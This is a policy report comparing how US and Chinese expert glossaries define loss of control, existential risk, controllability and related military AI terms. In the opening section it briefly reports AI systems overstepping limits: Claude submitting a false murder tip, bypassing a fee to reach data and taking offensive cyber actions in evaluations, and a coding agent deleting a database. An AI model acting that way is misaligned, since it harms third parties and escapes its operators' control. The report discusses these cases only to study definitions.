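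The Chinese definition fits better, but not perfectly. Nobody at Anthropic intended a false murder tip, though the model had been told to perform example tasks, and submitting a form is arguably one. When Claude got around a fee to reach some data, it may have been pursuing its assigned objective by unapproved means, and Li's definition mentions only objectives. However, his overview also counts a failure to follow "established rules", which would include most of the October cases.

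The gap between objectives and means is clearer in an earlier group of incidents, from Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic assessed these in September 2026 and considers them significantly more severe than the October incidents. Claude's actions were misaligned, but the models kept working on the exercises Anthropic had set and sometimes tried to stop. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation. Read strictly, Li's definition could mean that an agent that wipes the wrong database is out of control, while one that attacks a real system to complete its exercise is not, as long as people can still intervene. Li very likely did not intend this result.

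For the planned US-Chinese channel for AI incidents, these differences would affect which events each government expected to hear about.

### Disagreement among English-language researchers

English-language definitions of loss of control differ from one another as much as American definitions differ from Chinese ones, so it is too simple to say that Americans define the term narrowly and Chinese experts define it broadly. Stix and colleagues reviewed the literature hoping to find a definition that policymakers could use, and didn't find one. Researchers disagree about whether the term applies only to AI that is more intelligent than humans or to any sufficiently capable machine, and about whether to emphasise control or oversight.

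They also differ on whether loss of control includes cases where people can get control back. The International AI Safety Report, written by a large international group of experts, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines it more broadly, as humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Stix and colleagues concluded that the deleted database would count as loss of control under the European code but not under the report.

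An American bill comes closest to the Chinese wording. As Stix and colleagues quote it, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act counts it as loss of control when a system "operates beyond the scope intended", pursues goals its designers or operators didn't intend, or deviates from their rules. Because it includes breaking rules, the bill would cover Claude's workarounds more clearly than Li's definition does. If Congress passed it, US law on this point would be closer to the Chinese glossary than to the American one.

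| Event | US glossary | Chinese glossary | EU code of practice | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent deletes a database but people can stop it | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| A terrorist gets weapons knowledge from a model | No | Yes, under the weapons passage | Doubtful | No |
| Claude's unintended actions on real websites | Probably not | Probably | Arguably | No |

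Even the Chinese weapons passage resembles some English-language uses of "loss of control" outside AI, which also concern the wrong people getting hold of something dangerous. Stix and colleagues found that in the nuclear industry, the term can mean losing licensed radioactive material. In US defence documents, it can mean that an adversary gains control of a nuclear or autonomous weapon, or that someone has lost or stolen information.

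Stix and colleagues started with 130 works and found 40 scenarios that met at least one of four definitions of loss of control, but only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage. They divide loss of control into three degrees. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain, with damage of up to about $1.4 billion, a limit based on a US government threshold for national-level events. "Bounded" loss of control exceeds that limit, and people can contain it with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction.

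This scheme could help the two glossary teams debate where to set the threshold instead of what the term means. It would class the deleted database and the October Claude cases as deviations, which the Chinese definition tends to include and the American one tends to leave out. One weakness is that Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage to measure both how severe an event is and how hard it is to stop, so the scheme can't easily distinguish a severe event that is quickly stopped from a mild one that is hard to stop.

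In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue that even researchers who discuss loss of control at length rarely define control. This criticism applies to the American entry but not to Li's, which begins by defining control. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose control, and that whether control has been lost always depends on who is supposed to have it and at what level. A government that wants to keep weapons knowledge from terrorists could therefore lose control even though the developer still has full control of its model. Their definition partly supports the Chinese passage, but it is so broad that many ordinary failures would also count as loss of control.

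### Catastrophic and existential risk

The nine risk terms of 2025 are harder to compare because a search did not find the text of the Chinese definitions, which CISS announced in a short notice with a download. This report therefore gives only the American definitions, and guessing the Chinese ones from the entry on loss of control would be a mistake.

Brookings defines a risk as catastrophic if the event would permanently harm 20% or more of a country's people, or immediately make 50% or more of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. A risk is existential if the event would meet either threshold for the whole world. The population threshold is about 68 million people in the United States, around 80,000 in Iceland and more than 1.6 billion worldwide.

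Most researchers use "existential" for something much worse. Stix and colleagues describe an existential catastrophe as one that could destroy humanity's long-term potential, with extinction as the obvious example. An event could meet the American definition of "existential" and leave four fifths of humanity unharmed. The infrastructure threshold is even lower, because the damage need not be permanent. Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, which stopped trains and disrupted phone networks. If the blackout put half of either country's infrastructure out of use, it met the American definition of a catastrophe. A similar worldwide blackout would then be an existential event, even if power returned everywhere by the next morning.

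The glossary's source for the percentages is *How Much Is Enough?*, a book by Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith on American defence planning in the 1960s. The Pentagon then estimated how much damage it had to be able to inflict on the Soviet Union to deter an attack, and one of its standards was destroying a fifth to a quarter of the population and half of industry. The experts seem to have adapted this measure of what a government would find intolerable into a measure of existential risk. Negotiators can still use the numbers as a starting point for debate, and Stix and colleagues had found no numerical definition of "existential catastrophe" in the literature.

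Neither American definition mentions AI, so a pandemic or an asteroid would fit both. Chinese readers may expect definitions tied to AI. In September 2025, for example, a commentary from Tsinghua CISS described "existential risks" from "frontier models" as an American emphasis that draws attention to Silicon Valley's most advanced systems.

### Controllability, escalation and strategic stability

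The American glossary defines AI controllability as the ability to "understand, regulate, and manage" how a system makes decisions and what it produces. This standard is demanding because nobody fully understands how today's large models reach their answers. The American terms therefore leave a wide range of cases in which a model falls short of controllability but nobody has lost control of it. Li, by contrast, treats anything short of control as loss of control. A separate American term, "governability", includes the ability to switch off a misbehaving system, which the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also requires.

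The two definitions of escalation cover military activity in general. Escalation happens when fighting grows in intensity or scope and crosses a threshold that at least one participant considers significant, or provokes a response that does. A state may therefore escalate by crossing a threshold that only its opponent knew about. Escalation is intentional if the state intended the result, and unintentional if it came from an accident or from a deliberate act whose effect the state failed to foresee. If a drone's software attacked a ship that no official had meant to attack, any resulting escalation would presumably be unintentional, even though the software had selected the target.

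An "out of control AI-powered military crisis" can start in two ways. A technical failure or a weapon's design might set off a chain reaction that governments can't stop quickly, if at all. Or a government might use an AI-enabled weapon when governments can't confidently tell which of their own actions will escalate the crisis, or whether the other side is escalating deliberately. In the second case, the AI could be working perfectly while governments lose control of events. So the American team also sometimes uses "control" to mean something other than control of a machine, and has less reason to find the Chinese weapons passage strange.

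The American definition of strategic stability is an impermanent condition in which neither side "has a rational incentive" to use military force against the other first. A Chinese article outside the glossary, Ding and Jiang's *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* (2025), suggests how usage may differ. It divides strategic stability into crisis stability and arms-race stability. It argues that American military AI could damage crisis stability by encouraging a pre-emptive nuclear strike, and arms-race stability by setting off competition in AI weapons and making each side's forces less transparent. If both countries bought thousands of autonomous drones and neither gained a reason to attack first, strategic stability in the American sense would be intact, but Ding and Jiang could still say that the build-up had damaged it.

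## The explanation from intellectual tradition and security culture

Dong Ting of CISS thinks the two teams define terms differently because they start from different ways of thinking about technology and security. At the Brookings webinar in January 2025, she gave the example of meaningful human control. She said that in discussing the term, the experts were mapping how "different technological traditions, security cultures and risk perceptions" shape each side's understanding of AI. On this account, the two teams can share a worry and still describe it differently, without either being confused or bargaining.

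Dong named the three influences together and didn't define them, but each would affect a definition in its own way.

A country's technological tradition is what its engineers and philosophers have learned to assume about machines and intelligence, and it would affect what they treat as essential in a definition. Experts who think people learn mainly by doing might define control by what operators do while a weapon is in use, and experts with more faith in prior knowledge might define it by what operators understand before launch. The entries on meaningful human control roughly follow this pattern, since the Chinese entry requires confirmation at critical points and the American entry requires informed operators. But such a fit is easy to find after the fact, and one detail goes against it, because only the American entry requires training, which is also a way of learning from experience.

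A security culture is a society's shared assumptions about what needs protecting and from whom, so it would affect which harms a term covers. Sheehan and Singer found that control over politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules so far, and they describe the Communist Party's fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Li Qiang's definition of loss of control doesn't mention threats to political order, though one might therefore expect a Chinese definition of an AI risk to include them. His entry does extend the term to weapons knowledge, which partly fits the explanation because it involves a state keeping dangerous information from the public.

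Risk perception is how likely and how serious people think a danger is. It would affect where a definition sets its threshold, and it should change faster than the other two when new evidence arrives. Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, complained in 2022 that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* Someone with that view would want a low threshold for loss of control, like Li's. But some Americans want one too, including the two senators whose bill comes close to Li's wording.

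### The disagreement over artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or surpasses people at most or all mental tasks. Ryan Hass, who moderated the webinar, had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical than the Americans about when or whether AGI would arrive, and he asked the Chinese panellists why.

Dong's answer was partly philosophical. She said that the Chinese approach to intelligence is rooted in empiricism, the view that knowledge comes from experience, and she cited a saying about gaining wisdom from setbacks. In this view, intelligence keeps approaching absolute truth but never fully reaches it. She said that Western philosophy also allows for metaphysical knowledge that goes beyond experience, which might make Westerners more confident that AGI is achievable.

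This argument has some merit. AGI is an endpoint, and someone who thinks of intelligence as an endless process has a reason to doubt that an endpoint exists. It would also explain how someone could be sceptical about AGI but enthusiastic about AI. Dong said that many Chinese experts expected breakthroughs within about five years but weren't convinced that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, were the only way to get there.

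However, the philosophical contrast is much too simple. Western philosophy includes empiricists such as Locke and Hume, and language models learn from an enormous number of examples. Dong could reply that text is only second-hand experience, a criticism some Chinese scientists make. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025) quotes Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, who argued that human-level AI would have to be "embodied in the world".

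A bigger problem is that the Chinese scientist who appeals most openly to Chinese thought isn't an empiricist. Song-Chun Zhu, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, told Yuan (*Song-Chun Zhu*, 2025) that China should create world-class technology "through Chinese thought". But he believes that intelligence is rooted in "subjective idealism", which gives the mind priority over the outside world, and he wants to build machines driven by values rather than data. He also thinks general AI is achievable. If Chinese tradition can support both Dong's view and Zhu's, it doesn't predict much about how a Chinese expert will define a term.

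Lu Chuanying, another panellist, said that in his personal view the current technological path would not lead to AGI. The systems he had used were very good at generating text and images, and he expected more data and computing power to improve them but not to turn them into AGI.

Those doubts date from January 2025, and AI systems have since done things that some sceptics thought language models were unsuited to. Zhu had said that the models lacked mathematical reasoning, and the president of Tongji University had called their logical reasoning weak. In July 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students, and wrote out their proofs in ordinary language. AI systems have since proved results that mathematicians had left open for decades, and AI agents often finish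 software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Lu's description of what AI can do is therefore badly out of date, although these results don't show whether AGI is close, which depends on the definition, or whether a machine has to learn by acting in the physical world, as some critics think.

Lu returned to the subject in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, where he described the American approach as a "model-centric path" whose ultimate goal is AGI. The government funds basic research and plans strategy, and a handful of large companies concentrate computing power and data on making models more capable. He described China's approach as a "general-purpose infrastructure path". China builds computing networks and data systems, opens up industries where companies can apply AI, and treats general intelligence as a capability to spread through the economy rather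 than an end-point. Lu thought that the American path risked locking the country into one technology, and that the Chinese path was harder to coordinate and made breakthroughs hard to predict.

Lu draws a contrast similar to Dong's but explains it differently. He calls each country's path a rational choice given its institutions, stage of development and strategic aims, and he doesn't mention philosophical tradition. If he is right, Chinese caution about AGI could disappear within a few years of a change in policy. He also no longer says that current methods will fail, only that the realisation of AGI remains very uncertain.

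Lu's claim that China's strategic documents don't explicitly use the concept of AGI needs qualifying. Three months before he made it, the government had published a five-year plan that called for "exploring pathways towards AGI development", as *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) translates it. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* translates the same term as "general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese, 通用人工智能, allows both. According to the translator's note on Zhu's interview, Chinese writers who use the term usually mean broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition. So Lu may be right about the English concept, and some of the disagreement at the webinar may have come from experts forecasting different things under the same name.

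### Disagreement within each country

Xiao Qian told the webinar that Chinese experts have a "very fierce debate" about AGI. Some scientists strongly believe it is coming in the near future, she said, while others, including Lu, don't. Huang Tiejun, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has forecast since 2015 that it will arrive around 2045. Among the skeptics, the computer scientist Mei Hong has warned that people exaggerate AI's isolated successes and promise too much, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism*.

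Researchers at American companies and universities are split in much the same way. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that language models had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", whereas Geoffrey Hinton thought that making the models larger would fix some of their defects. Hannas and colleagues concluded that the Chinese criticisms resemble those of international experts because both groups face the same problems and talk to each other regularly. Harry Shum, a Chinese critic and former Microsoft executive, attributed his view to Gary Marcus of New York University.

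Hannas and colleagues also searched for Chinese papers on general AI and language models, and picked out 24 that address the models' shortcomings. Several of the scientists who had voiced this criticism in public helped write these papers, which shows that the criticism is serious research. The sample doesn't show how common the criticism is, because the search was designed to find it.

The same report suggests a reason for Chinese scepticism based more on security culture than philosophy. Nobody can fully see how a large language model produces its answers, so a government that censors information can't easily control those answers. Zhu's value-driven machines would appeal to such a government. The wish for control may well be part of why the state supports other approaches, although Hannas and colleagues offer it as a likely motive and don't cite officials who admit to it.

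Dong also gave a commercial reason. She said Chinese start-ups have to add AI to existing businesses and make money quickly, while a more established venture capital market gives American companies more freedom to pursue speculative, long-term research. If this explanation is right, a Chinese company that doesn't depend on venture capital should pursue AGI as eagerly as an American one. DeepSeek, which started with a hedge fund's money, does so. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes AGI as the company's aim and as a goal that other Chinese companies and institutes share. DeepSeek is only one company, but it fits the commercial explanation better than the philosophical one. Dong has since moved further from the philosophical explanation, arguing in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025) that defining AI risk is a form of power.

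### How documents and experts in the two countries describe AI risks

McGlynn and Ding (2025) found strong or moderate overlap between Chinese and American documents on AI in several areas, including concerns about the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of systems. If the two countries had very different ideas of AI risk, we would expect the concerns in their documents to differ more. The study covered 44 documents on AI policy and corporate governance, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. McGlynn and Ding read them in the original languages, using an adapted version of AGORA, an archive of AI governance texts, and graded the overlap in perceived risks and in approaches to governance as strong, moderate or weak.

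This finding counts against the view that Chinese and American experts see different dangers. However, the study was meant to find topics the two countries could discuss, its Chinese sample was twice as large as its American one, and governments and companies publish documents partly to look responsible. Two governments can also list the same risk in their documents when one spends heavily on reducing it and the other does nothing.

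Wasil and Durgin (2024), in *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, collected public statements by scientists, officials and policymakers. They found people in both countries who worried about AGI, AI that rapidly improves itself, and systems that escape human control. Because they searched for people who acknowledged extreme risks, their collection shows that these worries exist in both countries but not how many experts have them.

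In a 2024 security standard for generative AI, one of Wasil and Durgin's Chinese examples, regulators told companies to be careful with models that can "deceive humans, self-replicate, or self-modify". Those are almost the same abilities that the American glossary lists as possible causes of loss of control. The regulators also told companies to suspend users who entered illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day. Wasil and Durgin found no American equivalent to this concern with political speech.

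Some of this similarity comes from contact between researchers. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), Chinese interest in AI safety began with a small group of scientists in the late 2010s, and prominent Chinese figures later took part in international meetings and statements.

#### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys of AI researchers show a large difference between regions, but in the opposite direction from the one Dong described. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which researchers forecast when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median forecast was 28 years among researchers with first degrees from China and 76 years among those with first degrees from the United States. A 2019 survey, reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), found that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI in about half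 the time expected by those educated in North America.

Both surveys predate ChatGPT. Many of the Asian respondents were working outside Asia, which suggests that something from their education or upbringing stayed with them after they moved. That influence made them more confident about human-level AI, whereas Dong's philosophical account predicts that it would make them more cautious. The dialogue's Chinese experts are mostly scholars of international relations and law, so their scepticism may come from their profession more than their nationality.

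*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that the median researcher educated in Asia gave AI a 10% chance of causing human extinction, compared with 5% for those educated in North America or Europe. The Asian group gave an extremely good outcome a 15% chance, compared with 10% for the North American group. These differences are small, "Asia" includes much more than China, and the framing of the questions is controversial. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

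Familiarity with AI safety may predict experts' concern better than nationality does. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with basic ideas in AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. If Chinese and American experts have read different things, a difference that looks cultural could shrink once they read the same papers.

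The evidence on how people rank AI among threats comes from students, not experts. In *Survey*, Corvino and Li (2024) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, and 80% agreed that AI would do more good than harm. In the version posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, students ranked AI last among possible threats to human existence, yet 85% wanted the government to regulate it. That combination of optimism and support for regulation might be a sign of a distinct security culture. But Corvino and Li didn't question a comparable group of American students, so the results can't show how far the two countries differ.

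### What evidence would support the explanation

Defenders of Dong's view can reasonably reply to this overlap that tradition could still decide which risks people put first and how they describe them, even if it doesn't decide which risks they list. Chinese and American documents could both name loss of control, for example, with one using the term for a machine that nobody can stop and the other for anything short of full control. A study that compares lists of concerns would count that as agreement.

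The best evidence for this explanation concerns security culture. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covers nearly thirty risks, many of them familiar to Americans, but its binding rules have mostly been about political content. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) found that the Chinese internet regulator's standards, issued in the name of AI safety, encode practices that fit the party's control of information. However, this evidence is about the regulation of domestic AI services, and a culture that shapes rules for chatbots may not shape how a military lawyer defines control over a weapon.

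The evidence for an inherited technological tradition is weaker. When Li wrote his CISS entry on loss of control, he had no established Chinese definition to repeat. Tradition could still have influenced him through the concept of control, but he took that concept from a technical work, not from philosophy.

A fairer test would ask Chinese and American experts in the same profession to define the same terms separately, without consulting official sources. If military lawyers from the two countries still disagreed in the way the glossaries do, tradition or culture would be a more plausible cause. Bilingual experts could define the terms in both languages to check whether the difference comes from the language. Experts in Taiwan would be especially useful because they share much of China's philosophical heritage but live under a very different government. If their definitions resembled the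 mainland ones, that would favour intellectual tradition as the explanation. If they resembled the American ones, the mainland's security culture and institutions would look more important.

Repeating the AGI question would also help, because a belief rooted in centuries of philosophy shouldn't change much in two years, whereas an estimate of what language models can do should have changed a great deal since January 2025. Some of the best evidence may be in the memos that the two teams exchanged before the first rounds, several years before any glossary entry. If the same differences appear there, they didn't begin with the sources the teams later chose to quote.

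## The explanation from doctrine, institutions and language

Many of the differences between the glossaries may come from the existing texts each team drew on, rather than from philosophy or security culture. Both teams wrote entries for the same 26 headings, and for most of them each team copied or adapted text already published by its own country's institutions. The entries usually differ where those source texts differ.

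### The texts behind the entries

The American experts relied most on the Pentagon. Brookings cites the 2021 edition of the Defense Department's dictionary of military terms eight times, for ordinary military words such as "ammunition" and "chain of command". It takes its definition of an autonomous weapon from the department's Directive 3000.09. The team drew on lists of terms for unmanned vehicles, published in 2004 and 2008 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, to define robots, unmanned systems and human-machine interaction. The definitions of deep learning and neural networks come from the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on AI.

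The Chinese experts used more varied sources. CISS cites the army's 2011 dictionary only once, for "weapons and equipment", and a military encyclopaedia for words such as "ammunition". It takes its definitions of machine learning, deep learning and neural networks from a national standard on AI terminology, GB/T 41867-2022. The entry on autonomous weapons comes from China's 2022 working paper for the United Nations. The definition of an autonomous control system, from a military dictionary published in 2000, lists servo actuators and digital-to-analog conversion but doesn't mention AI.

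The source a team uses can change what a term covers even when the two teams don't disagree. The American team took "human-machine interaction" from NIST's terms for unmanned vehicles, so its entry is about operators working with unmanned systems on a mission. The Chinese team consulted a national standard, adopted from an international one, on designing interactive computer systems, and its entry includes speech recognition and virtual reality. An officer asking a chatbot for a weather summary would fit only the Chinese definition. Neither country seems to gain anything from this difference.

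The teams' definitions match when they share a source. Both define an unmanned system as an "electro-mechanical system" that exerts its power to perform missions with no human operator on board. The American team quotes this from NIST's 2004 list. The Chinese entry has no footnote, but its phrasing is so unusual that it almost certainly comes from the same list, perhaps through a Chinese text.

Some citations also seem to have been chosen for convenience. The American definition of transparency comes from a draft that NIST published in August 2022 and replaced with a final version five months later, long before the glossary appeared. A team choosing definitions for strategic advantage would probably have been more careful.

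### Terms without a direct equivalent

The teams agreed on the headings together, so each had to define some terms that its own side doesn't normally use.

In the American entry, a **decision point** is a place and time at which a commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. The Chinese team offered "decision-making" as the nearest concept, which is something a commander does rather than a moment that planners foresee. The phrase in CISS's Chinese-language original is 定下决心, literally "settling one's resolve". A commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and decides what the troops will do.

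Suppose two delegations agreed that a human must be in charge at every decision point. An American officer might expect several decision points during one operation, such as when a group of drones reaches a river and must cross or turn back. A Chinese officer could expect only one, the commander's decision before the operation starts, and conclude that the agreement leaves everything after it to the machines.

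The mismatch over **chain of command** is less serious. The Chinese team used "command relationship" (指挥关系), which also means a line of authority from the top to the basic combat unit. The team added that this relationship can change when an operation requires it or the army reorganises its forces. American units also change commanders for particular operations, so the practical difference is probably small.

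The terms "intelligent" and "autonomous" cause more difficulty. The American sources classify weapons by autonomy, not intelligence. The American team apparently had no standard American definition of an "intelligent weapon", which would explain why it used a framework from NIST's 2008 list under that heading. The Chinese team could draw on what it called the views of Chinese scholars over the past 20 years, and its entry describes intelligent weapons as having different degrees of autonomy.

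A missile that uses image recognition to follow a ship an officer has already selected would be an intelligent weapon in the Chinese sense but only semi-autonomous in the American sense. An American who read that China was buying more "intelligent weapons", and took this to mean weapons that choose their own targets, could badly overestimate how many such weapons China had.

The Chinese team's definition of autonomy is also stricter than the American team's. The American team quotes a Pentagon definition under which an autonomous system may work with "minimal supervision" from people, while the Chinese team defines autonomous control as operating "without human intervention". A patrol boat that steers itself while a sailor occasionally corrects its course could be autonomous under the American definition but not the Chinese one.

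### Anquan

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In English, safety usually means protection from accidents, and security means protection from enemies. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, explained that the word often blurs the extreme risks that "AI safety" suggests abroad with much broader concerns, from the cybersecurity of models to politically sensitive content. A translator who picks one English word leaves out either accidents or the concerns about hacking and censorship. Some translators write "safety/security", which keeps both meanings but leaves readers to guess which one the author meant.

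Context can often show whether *anquan* means safety or security. In July 2024, the Communist Party called for a system to oversee AI *anquan* in a major policy document, and translated the word as "safety" in the English version. Sheehan thought this translation was right because the phrase came in a passage on public safety, after food, drugs and biological hazards, and the document dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. But when party leaders had earlier called for AI that was *anquan*, reliable and controllable, the context suggested they meant national security and China's own control of the technology.

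Translators and authors sometimes choose different English words for *anquan*. One Chinese standard for generative AI has "security" in the English title its authors gave it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated *anquan* as "safety" in most of the text, according to a note in its translation, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard on the same subject from the Standardization Administration of China, has *anquan* twice in its Chinese title, which CSET translated as "security" the first time and "safety" the second.

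The ambiguity has already affected how outsiders judge Chinese companies. In December 2024, 17 of them signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the English version translated as "AI safety and security". A Carnegie researcher saw the pledge as evidence that Chinese and foreign developers largely agreed on safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project replied that ten of the signatories had also contributed to the new national standard, which lists 31 main *anquan* risks and puts violations of "core socialist values" first. A company could therefore sign the pledge sincerely while thinking of both AI that escapes human control and chatbots that contradict the government's position on Taiwan.

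The Chinese glossary has the same problem on a smaller scale. In the English version, people must be able to use acceptable autonomous weapons "safely", and two pages later weapons should be "secure", but the Chinese word is *anquan* both times. The entry on trustworthy AI calls for "ensuring social security", which can be read as a reference to pensions, although the Chinese phrase is about keeping society safe.

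### How translation changes the entries on control

The entry on "loss of control" is bilingual, so readers can compare Li Qiang's English with his Chinese. He starts from a modern Chinese dictionary's definition of *kongzhi* (控制), or "control", which includes keeping a thing within its limits. CISS translates this part as "making something not going overboard", which is ungrammatical and obscures what the definition implies, that a system that exceeds its limits is out of control even if someone could still switch it off. This may help to explain why Li's definition is broader than the American one, though English speakers also use "out of control" this way, for example to describe a rowdy party that the host could end at any moment.

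Elsewhere, loss of control means people lose their ability to "manipulate and manage" a system. The Chinese word translated as "manipulate", 操纵, can mean manipulating a person, but here it means operating a machine. The translation could puzzle an American reader, because in English-language writing on AI, manipulation is usually something a system does to people.

The translation of the definition matters more. The Chinese text uses 不能 ("cannot") in both halves: either the system cannot operate according to the goals people intend, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The English version uses "fails to" for the system and "are unable to" for the humans. A single mistake is a failure, but "cannot" suggests a lasting inability. A coding agent that deletes one database and then works normally is thus a less obvious case of loss of control under the Chinese wording than under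 the English. Some of the Chinese definition's apparent breadth may therefore come from the translation.

Li's English quotation from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 reverses the meaning of a sentence about how extremists might use AI to learn about weapons. The Chinese text says this could happen if people cannot manage the knowledge effectively, but the English begins "Without insufficient management", which literally means that good management would cause the danger. China Daily's report on the framework gives the intended meaning. Most readers will guess what Li meant, but negotiators shouldn't have to. The error may not be Li's, because his English title for this danger matches the one that the Carnegie Endowment quotes from the framework.

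The older glossary has similar problems. Its Chinese heading for "meaningful human control" is 有目的的人类控制, literally "purposeful human control", but in the English debate "meaningful" means that the control is real. The Chinese entry also requires a human to make the final confirmation at critical points, and the English version omits "final". Restoring the word makes this entry easier to reconcile with the one on the chain of decision, because a person could give the final confirmation after the AI system had confirmed the target.

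Another change weakens a safeguard. The Chinese text requires that people be able to halt an acceptable autonomous weapon at any time. The English requires only that the weapon "allow human intervention", which could mean adjusting its course.

The English version also leaves out part of the entry on AI. In the missing passage, the computer scientists Zhang Bo, Zhu Jun and their colleagues argue that safe and trustworthy AI needs knowledge as well as data, algorithms and computing power. The passage would have helped American readers understand why some Chinese experts doubted that more data and computing power would be enough to reach general intelligence.

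### What each military has published

At a Brookings webinar in January 2025, Jacquelyn Schneider said there had been "a bit of an asymmetry" throughout the dialogue. She said the United States had published policies on military AI and discussed them in public, while the American side was still waiting for comparable public texts from China.

By then, China had published a foreign ministry position paper on regulating military AI (December 2021) and the working paper on autonomous weapons (2022). But it addressed these papers to other governments and used them to propose rules for all countries, whereas Directive 3000.09 binds the Pentagon's own officials.

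This helps to explain why the two entries on autonomous weapons are hard to compare. The American team could copy a working definition from the Pentagon, while the Chinese team had no public equivalent and reproduced part of a diplomatic argument. The Chinese team's two members from a military university may know of internal rules, but they could hardly quote them in a public glossary.

Readers of the English version also can't see how much the Chinese glossary draws on official policy. CISS defines **controllability** as building human judgment into an AI system from research to use, so that people can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate it. In the Chinese version, a footnote traces this definition to two foreign ministry position papers, one on military AI and one on AI ethics, and to a guide to technical standards. The English version has no footnote there, so an American reader could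 easily take the definition for the scholars' own view.

The main addition since the webinar is China's November 2025 white paper on arms control, which has a section on military AI. In that section, China insists that humans bear ultimate responsibility and that "all relevant weapons systems are under human control", and calls for a quality control system and a way of responding to risks. But the section doesn't define human control, name the officials who must approve a weapon or describe any tests. As of early December 2026, China doesn't appear to have published an equivalent of the American directive, so Schneider's point still largely holds.

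The white paper also contains a translation problem. Its English section on AI says that China "advances its military intelligence". In English, "military intelligence" means spying, but here it almost certainly refers to using AI to make the armed forces more "intelligent", as in "intelligent weapons".

### Where the sources don't decide the definition

The available texts best explain the uncontroversial entries. For the terms that matter most in arms control, at least one team usually had no text to copy or didn't cite one.

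| Term | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | National Security Commission on AI (2021) | Mainly national standard GB/T 41867-2022 |
| Autonomous weapon | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | UN working paper (2022) |
| Intelligent weapon | NIST terms for unmanned systems (2008) | The team's summary of Chinese scholarship |
| Meaningful human control | Horowitz and Scharre's primer (2015) | None cited |
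| Controllability | None cited | Foreign ministry position papers (2021 and 2022) and a standards guide (2023) |
| Loss of control | None cited | Governance Framework 2.0 (2025), other Chinese texts and Li's own reasoning |

Meaningful human control is the hardest case for this explanation. The Americans quoted a three-part definition, which the Chinese experts could have translated. Instead, the Chinese experts wrote "our understanding is" and set their own test of human confirmation. They cite no Chinese doctrine that required them to do this.

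Translation also can't account for the main disagreements, although it has made some differences look larger or smaller. The disagreements remain in the Chinese versions, where the Chinese entry on meaningful human control still requires a person to confirm an attack, while the American entry doesn't, and the Chinese entry on loss of control still includes weapons knowledge.

Both teams use international standards, but these narrow the gap only when both use the same one. The American entry on trustworthy AI quotes a definition from the IEEE, an international engineering association, and the Chinese team took its account of an AI system's life cycle from ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard on AI terms. The American entry on the life cycle uses a US source instead. It ends with continuous training and updates and doesn't mention withdrawing the system from service, which is the last stage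 in the ISO/IEC standard. A standard for AI in general also can't settle whether a person has to approve a strike.

The choice of source may also reflect an interest. China's diplomats wrote the working paper to argue for a narrow ban, and the Pentagon wrote its directive to let American forces develop autonomous weapons, subject to review. An expert who copies either text for convenience also copies the position it was written to defend.

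## The explanation from national interest

A rule on autonomous weapons restricts only the weapons that its definition covers. A government that wants to protect a weapon can therefore argue about the definition instead of opposing the rule, and can even support a complete ban if it covers only weapons that nobody plans to build. Critics accuse China of doing this. The United States also has an interest in its preferred phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", because the phrase lets each army decide how much human involvement is enough.

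### China's narrow ban

On 13 April 2018, Chinese diplomats told a United Nations expert group in Geneva that they wanted a treaty banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. The United States, Russia, France, Britain and Israel had rejected a ban. The same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous swarms of drones. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Kania, 2018) concluded from the two announcements that China's diplomacy was unlikely to stop it from building such weapons.

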